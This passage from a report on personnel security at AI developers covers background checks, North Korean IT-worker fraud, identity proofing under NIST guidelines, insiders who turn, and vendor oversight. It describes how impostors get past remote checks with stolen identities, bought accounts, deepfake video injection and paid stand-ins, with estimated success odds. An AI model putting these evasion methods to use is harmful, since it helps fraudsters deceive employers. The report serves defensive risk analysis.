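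Once the group has chosen someone with a clean record, the check can flag that person only by mistake, as it does with 5 percent of harmless people in the example. If all ten access seekers came from groups that chose this way, the check would flag an average of 0.5 of them, along with the same 500 harmless workers. Access seekers would make up one in a thousand of those flagged, the same share as in the whole workforce, so the employer would do as well by picking workers at random.

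This argument is weaker for small groups, because the person they send must be able to do the job. A small circle of hobbyists may have only one member whom a vendor would hire as an evaluator, and if that person has a conviction for computer fraud, the check can keep the group out. A government has many more people to choose from, so the check is weakest against the access seekers who could do the most damage. In the Mythos case, there is no evidence that anyone chose the contractor to get access. If the group did, it would have had good reason to send someone like the person Bloomberg described, who was already acceptable to a company that evaluates Anthropic's models.

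### Could better questions help?

Employers could ask about intentions instead of relying on records. They could interview applicants about their motives, require them to disclose affiliations, speak to people who know them, and keep new workers away from sensitive models for a while. These measures would do little to stop a professional spy. But most people who take a job to get access are presumably not professionals, and careless people do reveal their intentions. Some would also hesitate to apply if they expected questions.

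An interviewer could have asked the Mythos contractor why evaluation work appealed to them. They would likely have said that they love trying new models, which would have been both honest and what the company wanted to hear. A careless applicant might then have boasted about models they had already seen before release, but one who kept quiet about the channel would have been hard to tell apart from other applicants. Adding a lie detector test would create another problem, because these tests wrongly flag some honest applicants.

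Cost is a fairly weak objection to these interviews. Interviewing each of 50,000 workers for half an hour would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working full time for a year. Anthropic could easily pay for that, but a vendor that hires freelancers by the task probably wouldn't unless a client insisted. The vendor would also need interviewers who can tell an odd answer from a nervous one.

Asking applicants to disclose their affiliations fits this case better than any other measure, because the channel is the only unusual thing anyone has reported about the contractor. A form could ask whether the applicant belongs to a group that collects or shares information about unreleased models. An applicant who thought of the channel as a harmless hobby might have said yes. If the applicant lied, the company could have acted on the false statement later, but it would have had trouble discovering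 the lie. The channel was private, and a search for a person's legal name is unlikely to turn up what they do on Discord under a nickname. The question would also have missed anyone who joined after being hired, unless the company asked it again.

A reference check might have found a former colleague who remembered the contractor sharing screenshots of someone else's unreleased product. But applicants choose their own referees, so a member of the group could have named another member. Many freelancers on AI platforms have also never had a manager who knew them well enough to give a useful reference.

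A probation period doesn't depend on anyone telling the truth. If new workers handle only public models for their first three months, someone who wants to see an unreleased model has to do three months of ordinary work first, and the model may be on sale by then. That should deter a fair number of enthusiasts. It would deter a government's agent much less, since a government can wait, and it would not have stopped Snowden, who had been doing classified work for years.

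Whether probation would have helped in April 2026 depends on two facts that nobody has made public. The first is how long the contractor had been working when Mythos Preview appeared, because someone who had finished probation would already have had full access. The second is whether a new worker's account would have been any more tightly restricted than the contractor's was. That matters because probation only delays access that a company plans to grant, and the Discord group got into a model that nobody had decided to give it access to.

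## Is the person who was checked the person doing the work?

A background check can be accurate and still describe the wrong person. Suppose a vendor's new tester applies using the name, date of birth, degree and job history of a real engineer in Ohio who has never heard of the vendor. The checking firm confirms the degree and jobs, finds no convictions, and reports that the engineer may work in the United States. It also finds no match on a sanctions list, even if the tester works for a sanctioned government. These results are all true of the engineer, and a longer search would only find more facts about the engineer. Of the six items in a standard check, only identity proofing has a good chance of exposing the tester.

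North Korea has used this weakness for years to get computer workers hired by foreign companies. Most public information about this comes from American prosecutors, but one employer has described in some detail how it hired such a worker.

### The engineer KnowBe4 hired

In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, was looking for a software engineer for its internal AI team. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, by the company's chief executive (Sjouwerman, 2024), reports that staff interviewed the applicant four times by video, took up references and ran a background check, which came back clear. The applicant had stolen the identity of a real American, and the photo on the application was a stock picture altered with AI.

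The records search worked as it should, but it didn't establish that the records belonged to the applicant. The interviewers confirmed that the person on the screen matched the photo on the application, but the applicant had supplied that photo, so the match proved very little. They needed a picture from a source the applicant didn't control, such as the office that issued the American's passport. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that the altered picture also got the applicant past an ID check.

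The paperwork contained warnings. In a list of things to improve, Sjouwerman mentions that the names in the background check were inconsistent and advises against relying on emailed references alone.

KnowBe4 found out when security software on the laptop it had sent raised a malware alert on the evening of 15 July 2024. When the company's security staff got in touch, the new engineer blamed an attempt to fix a slow router, said they couldn't take a call, and then stopped answering. The staff isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert. In a follow-up, KnowBe4 (2024) explained that its software had blocked the malware, which was a type that steals data from web browsers. New employees could reach little besides email, Slack and Zoom until they finished their training, which limited what the engineer could have taken.

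The malware was unusual. Sjouwerman notes that these workers normally do the job, collect the salary and pass much of it to the North Korean government. An engineer who had only done the job would not have set off this alert, and might have finished the training and received proper access. KnowBe4's experience is a good argument for giving new staff very little access, but it doesn't show that employers usually find these workers on the first day.

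### The size of the North Korean schemes

Many of the workers live in China or Russia and pose as Americans when they apply for remote jobs. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it running so the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a home with many such machines a laptop farm.

These schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to a US Treasury figure cited by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The head of the FBI's cyber division told Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, that North Korea deploys thousands of such workers. CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked with the FBI, found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026 and believes it sees only a small part of the problem. These are all estimates, because the people involved try to hide what they do. The numbers from court cases are smaller but firmer.

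The table covers four helpers whom American judges sentenced in spring 2026. The figures for the first two come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, published in April, and those for the other two come from its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, published in May.

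| Helpers | Companies affected | Earned by the scheme | Paid to the helpers | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | more than 100 | more than $5 million | nearly $700,000, shared with four others | 9 years; 7 years 8 months |
| Erick Prince | more than 64 | more than $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

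Prince and Knoot were the seventh and eighth American laptop farmers to be sentenced within five months. In July 2025, a judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years for her part in one of the largest such schemes, which affected about 300 companies (Fortune, 2025). *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) describes raids on more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026. The following month, prosecutors announced charges over a scheme that they say took more than $3 million from about 70 companies. National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* reports that 14 people were charged, two of whom had been arrested.

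The Wangs' network used the identities of at least 80 Americans. Prosecutors allege that some of its members went to background-check firms to choose whose identity to steal (Lyngaas, 2026, *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*). The group of five in the previous section's example could send whichever member had no record, but an identity thief can choose among millions of strangers and pick one with both a clean record and a suitable degree. Stolen identities are also for sale. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income* describes a broker from Kyiv who sold them to North Korean workers, who then used them to get jobs at 40 American companies. The broker received five years in prison.

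North Korean IT workers seem to take these jobs mainly for the salaries, but the jobs also give them access. The FBI has seen them copy employers' code to their own accounts and, once discovered, hold it for ransom, according to Help Net Security's *North Korean IT workers are extorting employers, FBI warns* (2025).

### How close this comes to AI developers

The documented case closest to an AI developer involves a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone abroad who was working with the Wangs accessed one of the contractor's laptops and took technical data that US law forbids exporting without permission. The Justice Department doesn't name the contractor or most of the other companies affected. They may include leading AI developers or their data vendors, but there is no public evidence that they do.

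Vendors are an obvious route for impostors. In July 2025 the FBI called contract work a common way for North Korean IT workers to find employment. Prince, one of the helpers in the table, ran a company called Taggcar that supplied client firms with "certified" IT workers, whom Prince knew to be abroad and using false or stolen identities. The clients would have had Taggcar's assurance that somebody had checked the workers, but Taggcar was part of the fraud.

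Honest vendors can give the same false assurance. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, told Lyngaas that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds. Barnhart also warned that some workers join subcontractors to reach bigger targets. If an AI developer hires agency engineers through two layers of vendors, its own staff could easily never have met them.

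Even organisations with strict hiring rules have failed to detect North Korean IT workers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency* reports that in July 2026 the FBI discovered one who had been working for a US federal agency. An FBI official called it "a little bit baffling" that the agency's process had let the worker through. The FBI hasn't named the agency or said whether the worker was an employee or a contractor. Outside experts thought the worker was more likely to be a contractor, because federal employees go through extensive checks.

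### Accounts for sale

On data-labelling platforms, a worker may be able to buy an account that has already passed the platform's checks, without having to steal an identity. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar companies. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to such accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider's reporters alerted it. The main platforms forbid the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards, but sellers kept advertising "verified" accounts on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

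Removing a worker doesn't always keep them out either. Futurism, citing an investigation by Inc. magazine, reports that some contractors Scale AI had caught submitting nonsense to a project for Google used a VPN to hide their location and come back.

This evidence is fairly thin. We can't tell from a count of Facebook groups how many accounts changed hands, and some sellers were offering fake accounts to cheat buyers. No one has shown that a buyer wanted anything other than paid work. AlgorithmWatch attributes the demand to the Western wages that people in poorer countries can earn with an account, and most buyers probably do the labelling just as well as the person who sold them the account.

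When an account is sold, though, the AI developer doesn't know who is reading its prompts and unreleased outputs, and a buyer with worse motives wouldn't have to pass any check. Anthropic's count of about 50,000 people with access to its human feedback platforms would also be too low if some of them had shared or sold their accounts.

### What good identity proofing requires

The US government's current standard on identity proofing is Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2025. They wrote it for federal online services, but private companies may adopt it. They divide the work into three steps:

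1. Resolution singles out one real person from everybody with similar details.
2. Validation establishes that the documents are genuine and that the details agree with a reliable source.
3. Verification establishes that the applicant is the person to whom those documents belong.

A stolen identity gets through resolution easily, because it belongs to a real person. It may also get through validation if the thief has the real documents or good copies. KnowBe4's process failed at verification.

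The standard has three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out the requirements for each. The standard also grades identity documents. A student card might count as "fair", while "strong" evidence carries a photo or other biometric and comes from an issuer under public oversight. "Superior" evidence, such as an electronic passport, also has a digital signature that a computer can check.

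| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it happens | remotely or on site | remotely or on site | on site, with a trained agent attending |
| Documents | one, fair or better | one superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | same as IAL2 |
| Link to the applicant | for example, a code sent to the applicant's phone | for example, a face comparison or a code posted to a confirmed address | usually a comparison of the applicant's face with the strongest document |
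| Biometric sample kept | not required | not required | required |
| Meant to stop | mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data | basic forgery and stolen documents | advanced forgery and theft |

The step from IAL2 to IAL3 matters most for a developer worried about a well-organised group. At IAL3 the applicant must appear in person, and an agent checks their face or fingers for putty, glue or other foreign material. The proofing organisation owns the cameras and scanners, so the applicant can't feed them a fake picture. The agent may attend by video if the applicant sits at a kiosk that the organisation controls. Earlier editions called this supervised remote proofing, and it could help a vendor whose freelancers live in many cities.

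Remote proofing can be good, but Temoshok and colleagues allow it a certain amount of error. An automated scanner may accept up to one forged document in ten. A face check must stop more than 93 percent of attempts to impersonate someone, for example with a mask. Suppose a forger has to beat both, that both perform exactly at those limits, and that success at one doesn't affect the other. The forger then gets through in about 0.7 percent of attempts. For a lone applicant that is a poor bet, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

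1 − (1 − 0.007)^100 ≈ 0.5

Good products should do better than the limits, and a vendor that notices repeated failures can block the group behind them. But the FBI says North Korean workers pay freelancers to apply for as many jobs as possible, so a hundred attempts is plausible.

### Artificial faces and voices

Seeing and hearing an applicant in a remote interview used to be a rough check on identity, but it is now much less reliable. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* reports that North Korean groups use software to disguise their accents in interviews and put their own faces into stolen identity documents. The FBI official who discussed the federal agency case said the groups use AI at every stage, from the application to the job itself.

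Temoshok and colleagues also describe injection attacks, in which a fake video replaces the camera's picture before it reaches the person or program examining it. They write that all types of remote proofing are vulnerable to these attacks in some way, including a live video call with a trained agent. They require organisations to look for signs that the picture doesn't come from a real camera. An agent on a video call must also make unexpected requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face, which can make a fake face break up.

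These tests are useful, but some will become less effective. The standard directs agents to look for odd skin tones and sound that doesn't match the picture, but tools for making fake video have been eliminating faults like these. The FBI also suggests asking applicants for details about the place where they claim to live or study. This might catch a careless impostor, but one using a chatbot could probably answer most such questions.

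Meeting applicants in person avoids nearly all of this, and the FBI advises employers to hire in person as much as possible. For a vendor that recruits tens of thousands of freelancers, meeting each one would cost far more than the checks it buys now. Meeting only the few hundred people who might test a model without safeguards or work on a developer's code would be a much smaller burden.

### Checking again after hiring

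Identity proofing establishes who was present on the day of the check. A different person can start work the next morning, which is why the FBI recommends verifying remote workers' identities at the interview, when they start and throughout their employment.

At IAL3 the organisation keeps a biometric sample, so it can compare the person at work with the person it originally met. At the lower levels it may have nothing reliable to compare with. If KnowBe4 had stored an image from its video interviews, a later match would have shown only that the worker was the same impostor it had interviewed.

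In the United States, KnowBe4 now sends laptops to a nearby UPS shop, where the new employee has to show picture ID. This would make it harder for a worker in China using a stolen name to get the laptop, but it doesn't establish who will use it after it leaves the shop.

Sjouwerman also recommends getting remote staff on camera and asking about their current work. This test is easy to run and probably works better than checking a passport again, because a stand-in hired to appear on camera won't know why a recent piece of code failed. It suits engineers better than labellers, who may do hundreds of small tasks a day and not remember any of them. A labelling platform could instead ask for a photo of the worker's face at unpredictable times. Someone who bought an account would then need the seller to be available at all hours, which would make the account less attractive but still usable.

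### When the real person is in on it

Some owners of the identities take part, but all these measures depend on the owner being a victim, or at least hard to reach. In an October 2026 notice that Greig quotes, the FBI warned that North Koreans pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify false identities and provide fingerprints or urine samples. They look for people under financial stress and for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance. At least one American soldier has gone to prison for letting them use his identity.

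Such help costs little compared with the salaries it brings in. Knoot received about 6 percent of what the companies paid the workers, and Prince about 9 percent. The Justice Department reports that in another case two helpers earned at least $3,450 and $4,500 from a scheme that brought in about $1.28 million in salaries. An American who accepts such an offer could go to an IAL3 appointment with a genuine passport and pass. The background check would then accurately describe that American, even though somebody else would do the work.

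The FBI says that North Koreans increasingly win jobs with Western companies and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. An employer might have checked an American's background while paying a North Korean and sending its code to a freelancer who knows about neither of them.

Strong proofing still makes this harder to arrange. A thief abroad who uses a stolen name risks little, but the police can trace an American who lends their own name and face. Knoot was sentenced to 18 months in prison for a scheme that paid him $15,100, and some people who would rent out a spare room for laptops might refuse to give their fingerprints for that sum. Proofing can deter only helpers who know they are assisting a crime, and the North Koreans often tell them a cover story, such as claiming to be refugees from the war in Ukraine.

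Identity proofing doesn't reveal intentions either, and Temoshok and colleagues exclude decisions about a person's suitability from their standard. An IAL3 appointment probably would have confirmed the Mythos contractor's name but wouldn't have kept out the rest of the Discord group.

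## What about people who turn after they are hired?

Someone can pass every check honestly and still want to misuse their access three years later. The interviewer, referees and background-check firm may all have described the applicant correctly, because the motive did not exist yet.

Insiders who turn after they are hired seem to outnumber those who join intending harm. *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), a guide from NPSA, the British government's protective security agency, cites a study in which employees who had meant no harm when they joined carried out three-quarters of the insider acts. In many cases they had worked for the organisation for some years before they took advantage of their access. The agency, then called CPNI, analysed cases from Britain and abroad to find out how each one happened and what could have prevented it, according to its *Reducing Insider Risk*.

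If the same proportion held at AI companies, a perfect test of applicants' intentions would prevent at most a quarter of insider acts. The true figure could be lower, since investigators can't always establish what somebody intended on their first day. But a check can also reveal a history of fraud, and an applicant with that history may be more likely than others to take an opportunity later, even if they had no plan when they applied. NPSA accordingly lists poor pre-employment screening among the things that make an organisation vulnerable.

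### How a motive forms

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American association for people who work in intelligence, assumes that loyal employees do not suddenly become malicious, according to ClearanceJobs (2017). This is an assumption rather than a finding, but if it's right, colleagues have some time to notice a change.

The most detailed figures on motives concern spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. For the study, researchers at PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security, gathered press reports, biographies and other published accounts, looked for missing details in government investigation files, and coded each person's job, motive and method. Sixty-seven of the 209 began offending in 1990 or later.

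Money was a motive for 28 percent of those 67, down from 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s. It was still the most common motive, but 68 percent of the recent group received no payment. An employer who searched for debts would therefore have learned little about many of them. People can also fall into debt after the search, for example through gambling or divorce.

Grievances usually begin at work, so no check before hiring can find them. Security Magazine reports that revenge was the most common motive for insider attacks on critical infrastructure, and that the attackers had typically suffered a setback at work first. Muneeb Akhter fits this pattern because he deleted the government databases within about an hour of being fired, although he had misused his access long before. Employers have some influence over grievances. NPSA found that when managers fail to deal with problems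 at work, disaffection grows and insiders often go undetected for longer.

Divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause, were the second most common motive among the recent spies Herbig studied, at 22 percent. In AI development, ideology could also take a different form. An evaluator who took the job out of interest might come to believe that the developer is hiding a danger from the public, and leak the evaluation results. Some people would admire the leak, but the developer's background check could not have predicted it.

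A worker with an offer from a rival may just want to bring something useful to the next job, without any ill will toward their employer. They may also half believe that the work belongs to them because they did it.

Recruitment by a state may be less common than in spy stories. Sixty percent of Herbig's recent group volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. Outsiders can also threaten workers. CPNI (2021) distinguishes workers whom a third party recruits or coerces from those who act on their own initiative.

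Benjamin Bishop, one of Herbig's cases, was a contractor who worked on cyber defence at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii. He was a retired Army lieutenant colonel with a top secret clearance. In June 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference, and they became lovers. She asked for help with her research. Bishop took classified documents home to prepare his answers, and told her about nuclear war plans and missile defences. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he did report her, but under a masculine version of her name. Federal agents arrested him in March 2013, and a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

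Prosecutors didn't charge the student, so nobody has proved in court that she worked for a government. Either way, an investigator who examined Bishop before June 2011 could not have found the relationship. The reporting rule was meant to cover this kind of change, but it depended on Bishop telling the truth.

### What known cases leave out

The British study and Herbig's both cover only insiders who were discovered, and Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly others. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, covers Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017, and it also includes only discovered cases.

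This matters for the three-quarters figure, because people who join with a plan may be harder to catch than someone who loses their temper and deletes files, which gets noticed the same day. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She worked as a lawyer for several US government agencies from 1989, and her espionage became public only in 2013.

If employers discovered half of the people who turn but only a quarter of those who join with a plan, a sample of 75 people who turned and 25 who had a plan would come from a true total of 150 and 100. The true share who turned would then be 60 percent, not 75. These detection rates are invented, and the sample could instead understate the share who turned, since companies may dismiss an angry employee and never report it. The British figure is good evidence that many insiders turn after joining, but not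 that the share is exactly three-quarters.

A Swedish study from September 2026 avoids part of the problem by counting people who raised concern, whether or not they had harmed their employer. Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell (2026), in *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally*, examined 650 people who had applied for military training between 2010 and 2017 and passed a security screening. All of them later underwent an investigation that led to a decision about their access.

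In 361 of the 650 cases, or 56 percent, the main concern arose after the screening, on average about four years after the person's first assessment. In the other 289, the concern already existed, but the screeners had missed it, the applicant had kept quiet about it, or nobody had thought it serious enough to act on. These 289 cases leave more room for better screening than the British figure does.

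The two results are hard to compare because the British one is about what people intended, while most of the Swedish concerns were crimes, chiefly drug offences and violence. A young soldier with a drug conviction is a worry for the armed forces but is usually not a spy. The Swedish authorities also check the records of people in sensitive posts every day, a form of continuous vetting that is much better at detecting new convictions than new grievances.

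Lilja-Lolax and colleagues also tested whether the armed forces could have predicted these cases from intelligence tests and psychologists' interviews at the time of selection. Even combined with age and sex, these measures only slightly improved predictions of who would later face such an investigation. AI vendors probably shouldn't buy a personality test for applicants, at least until someone has tested it on their own kind of worker.

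Because real insider acts are rare and hard to observe, some researchers use invented scenarios. In *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat*, participants rated how likely they would be to commit such acts in situations described to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.7. This method allows large samples, but people may act differently after a bad year at work than they say they would in a scenario.

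### Linwei Ding at Google

*AI Security Priorities* described Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, as convicted of stealing trade secrets for China's benefit. A judge has since overturned his convictions for economic espionage, the charges that concerned China, but his convictions for trade secret theft stand.

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before joining Google, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The dates below come from that article, from the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* and from NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

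| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Google hires Ding as a software engineer |
| May 2022 | First known upload of confidential files to a personal account |
| around June 2022 | Ding discusses becoming chief technology officer of a start-up in China |
| early 2023 | Ding is founding an AI company of his own in China |
| spring 2023 | The uploads end |
| December 2023 | Ding downloads the files to a personal computer and resigns less than two weeks later |
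| March 2024 | Prosecutors indict Ding |
| January 2026 | A jury convicts Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage |
| August 2026 | The judge overturns the seven espionage convictions |
| September 2026 | The judge sentences Ding to one day less than a year in prison |

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

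Google hired Ding roughly three years before his first known upload. The prosecutors' account of the theft begins in May 2022, and nothing in it suggests that he joined Google to steal. A check in 2019 would have correctly found a qualified engineer with real past jobs.

Ding's first known upload came slightly before the first known talks about the job at the Chinese start-up, so it is unclear whether the job was his motive. He may already have been planning to leave, or the talks may have begun earlier than prosecutors could show. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have found it proved that Ding knew or intended, during the copying, that it would benefit the Chinese government. Courts demand more certainty than employers do, but an interviewer three years before the copying had little hope of predicting intentions that an 11-day trial could not establish.

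Google had better chances later. Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages over about a year, and prosecutors said that he never told Google about his links to either Chinese company. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his badge so that he would appear to be at the office. These activities left traces in network records, company registrations and badge records. When it announced the verdict, the Justice Department did not explain how Google discovered the theft, but about 19 months passed between the first upload and the download that preceded Ding's resignation.

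### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan involve a foreign contact and a job offer. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who was then an OpenAI engineer. The Indian Express reports that prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI said it had found a device there. No court has ruled on the charge, and Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to a request for comment.

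According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan may have turned after joining OpenAI, or he may have joined with a plan. To tell which, we would need to know when OpenAI hired him and when the contact with the royal began. The Indian Express gives neither date and doesn't explain how investigators identified him. His nationality is not evidence of a plan, and an AI company that turned away foreign engineers would lose many of its best applicants.

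The case has drawn attention to what employees can access. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers argue that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. According to people familiar with OpenAI's practices cited in the Indian Express article, anyone who could see the company's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled stores, and that the shared store does not contain model weights.

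Restricting access is a particularly good defence against people who turn, because it doesn't require anyone to notice the change. An engineer without access to a file can't open it, even if their loyalties change years after they were hired. Restricting access would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room, however.

### Are contractors riskier than employees?

Ding and Alfozan were both direct employees, but vendor staff can also run into debt, quarrel with a manager or hear from a rival. The Mythos contractor may have turned after taking the job. The main difference is who would notice. Google held Ding's badge records and network logs and employed the people who sat near him. With a vendor's worker, the AI company may have only an account name and a log of prompts, while the vendor knows the person but can't see what they do on the AI company's systems.

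Many security professionals seem to consider contractors a greater danger than ordinary employees. CIO Insight's *When Security Breaches Come From Within* describes a survey, taken after the Snowden case, in which 46 percent of respondents named contractors and service providers among the insiders who posed the largest threat, and 35 percent named ordinary employees. The most common answer, at 55 percent, was users with special privileges on the computer system, whoever employed them. The survey measured opinion, which may have been influenced by the fact that Snowden was a contractor.

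In Herbig's figures, contractors made up 12 percent of the spies who began before 1980, 11 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 21 percent of those who began later. Herbig thinks the increase likely reflects the government's heavy hiring of contractors after the September 2001 attacks. More contractors would produce more contractor spies even if each was no more likely to spy than before.

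To compare the risk per person, we would need to know how many contractors and employees had similar access. Of the 67 recent spies, 14 were contractors, 15 were civil servants and 16 were military personnel. Most of the others had jobs unrelated to their spying. Contractors made up 31 percent of those three groups. If they held a fifth of the jobs with similar access, they were nearly twice as likely to spy as the civil servants and military personnel, but if they held a third, they were slightly less likely. With only 14 contractors, a few undiscovered cases could also change the answer.

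Short contracts have mixed effects. As an invented example, suppose a post lasts five years, one worker in a thousand takes the job to misuse it, and another one in a thousand turns during each year of work.

| Who fills the post for five years | Chance that someone joined with a plan | Chance that someone turned | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Ten contractors, six months each | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

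The chance that someone turns is the same in both rows, because somebody does the work for five years either way. But each new hire could be a person who wanted the access all along. The example may be unfair to contractors, since many of the insiders in the British study had been in their organisations for some years. If people are more likely to turn the longer they stay, short contracts reduce that part of the risk. Short contracts also give the vendor a reason to check people again, if it treats each project as a new hire instead of reusing the old result.

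Turnover also increases the number of people who leave remembering sensitive information. Herbig lists 62 spies who held no security clearance when they began. Ten of them relied on their memory of classified information, and another two had kept classified material to sell after losing their access. A labeller who has spent six months applying a developer's scoring criteria will still remember many of them after their account is closed.

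Weaker ties could make grievances more likely. NPSA includes uncertain employment conditions among the circumstances that can make a worker more vulnerable, and labelling by the task is among the least certain kinds of work. It also considers line managers best placed to notice worrying behaviour, and many freelancers don't have one. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* recommends that employers support their staff so that problems are resolved early, but a platform with tens of thousands of freelancers is unlikely to notice a problem such as a divorce in one freelancer's life. On the other hand, someone who expects little from a client may feel less betrayed when the work stops than an employee who has worked there for ten years.

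Working for several clients gives a contractor more than one possible buyer for what they know, and it can also hide a bad history. INSA (2020) complains that problem insiders in American defence work can move freely between contractors and government agencies because the organisations don't share what they know about them. AI vendors draw on the same pool of freelancers, so one vendor could easily hire someone another has just removed for sharing an account.

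Most vendor staff, however, have access to much less than an engineer like Ding had. Someone who compares pairs of answers can leak a few prompts or spoil some training data, but can't copy two thousand pages about the design of a supercomputer. But narrow access is less of a safeguard when people work together. Of the 62 spies without a clearance in Herbig's data, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information.

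A person's access seems to be a better guide to the risk they pose than their type of contract. An agency engineer who can copy model weights is at least as dangerous as an employee with the same permissions, and probably somewhat more, because the developer knows less about the agency engineer. A typical labeller is less dangerous than either, although there are far more labellers. These are judgements, because no AI company or vendor has published the figures needed to test them: how many workers of each type had each kind of access, for how long, and how many misused it.

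## Who checks vendor staff, and what may they ask?

An AI company usually doesn't see the background checks on the people its vendors supply. The vendor orders the check, reads the result and decides whether to take the worker on, then assures the AI company that it has done so. The law also limits what either company may ask, including some of the questions most likely to reveal that a person wants the job for the access rather than the work.

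### From the AI company to the worker

Suppose a developer needs 200 chemists to grade a model's answers. Its contract with a large data vendor requires the vendor to run background checks on everyone it assigns, as far as local law permits. The vendor is short of chemists, so it pays a smaller recruiter in another country to find 50 and puts the same requirement in the recruiter's contract. The recruiter finds a chemist, gets the chemist's written consent and orders a check from a commercial firm.

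| | Part in the check | What it normally learns |
|---|---|---|
| Checking firm | searches the records | what the records contain, but little about the job |
| Recruiter | orders the check and decides | the full report |
| Data vendor | passes the requirement on | the recruiter's word that the chemist passed |
| AI developer | writes the requirement | the vendor's word that everyone passed |

If a background check shows an old conviction for computer fraud, someone at the recruiter has to decide whether it matters for a job grading chemistry answers, and that person may not know that the model has no safeguards.

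A developer could demand to see the reports, but this can create legal risks for both it and the vendor. In the United States, a company that accepts or rejects a vendor's workers individually starts to look like their employer, and a court may then hold it responsible for their wages or for discrimination against them. Workers also consent to a report for a particular purpose, and a vendor that passes reports on may face a lawsuit like the one against Mercor. Many developers therefore run their own checks only on the few outside workers who need a badge or access to the code.

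The vendor has little to gain from being strict. It earns money on each person it supplies and loses money on each person it rejects, while the developer suffers most of the harm if a model leaks. A good reputation is worth something to a vendor, but a client that can't see the checks will struggle to tell a careful vendor from a careless one.

Large clients often ask for an audit report as well, usually a SOC 2 report in the United States. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm describes a company's security controls and tests whether they worked over several months. The auditor may pick a sample of recent hires and look for evidence that each was checked. This can confirm that the vendor follows its own policy, but not that the policy is good, and the report won't include the results of any check. The sample may also come from the vendor's office staff, who are a small minority of the people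 working on the client's models.

Small audit samples often miss workers who were never checked. If 5 percent of a vendor's workers were never checked and the auditor picks 25 workers at random, the chance that all 25 were checked is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent.

### Two controls from NIST

NIST, the agency behind the identity-proofing standard, also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies borrow from it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists it among the standards the company's security programme draws on.

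The control called PS-7 covers the staff of outside providers, including firms that do testing and assessment. An organisation that adopts it has to do five things:

- set personnel security requirements for its providers
- put those requirements in writing
- make the providers comply with them
- have providers report, within a fixed time, when anyone with a badge, credentials or system privileges moves or leaves
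- monitor whether the providers comply

The reporting duty matters because a freelancer's account may stay open for months if nobody tells the developer that the freelancer has dropped out of the project.

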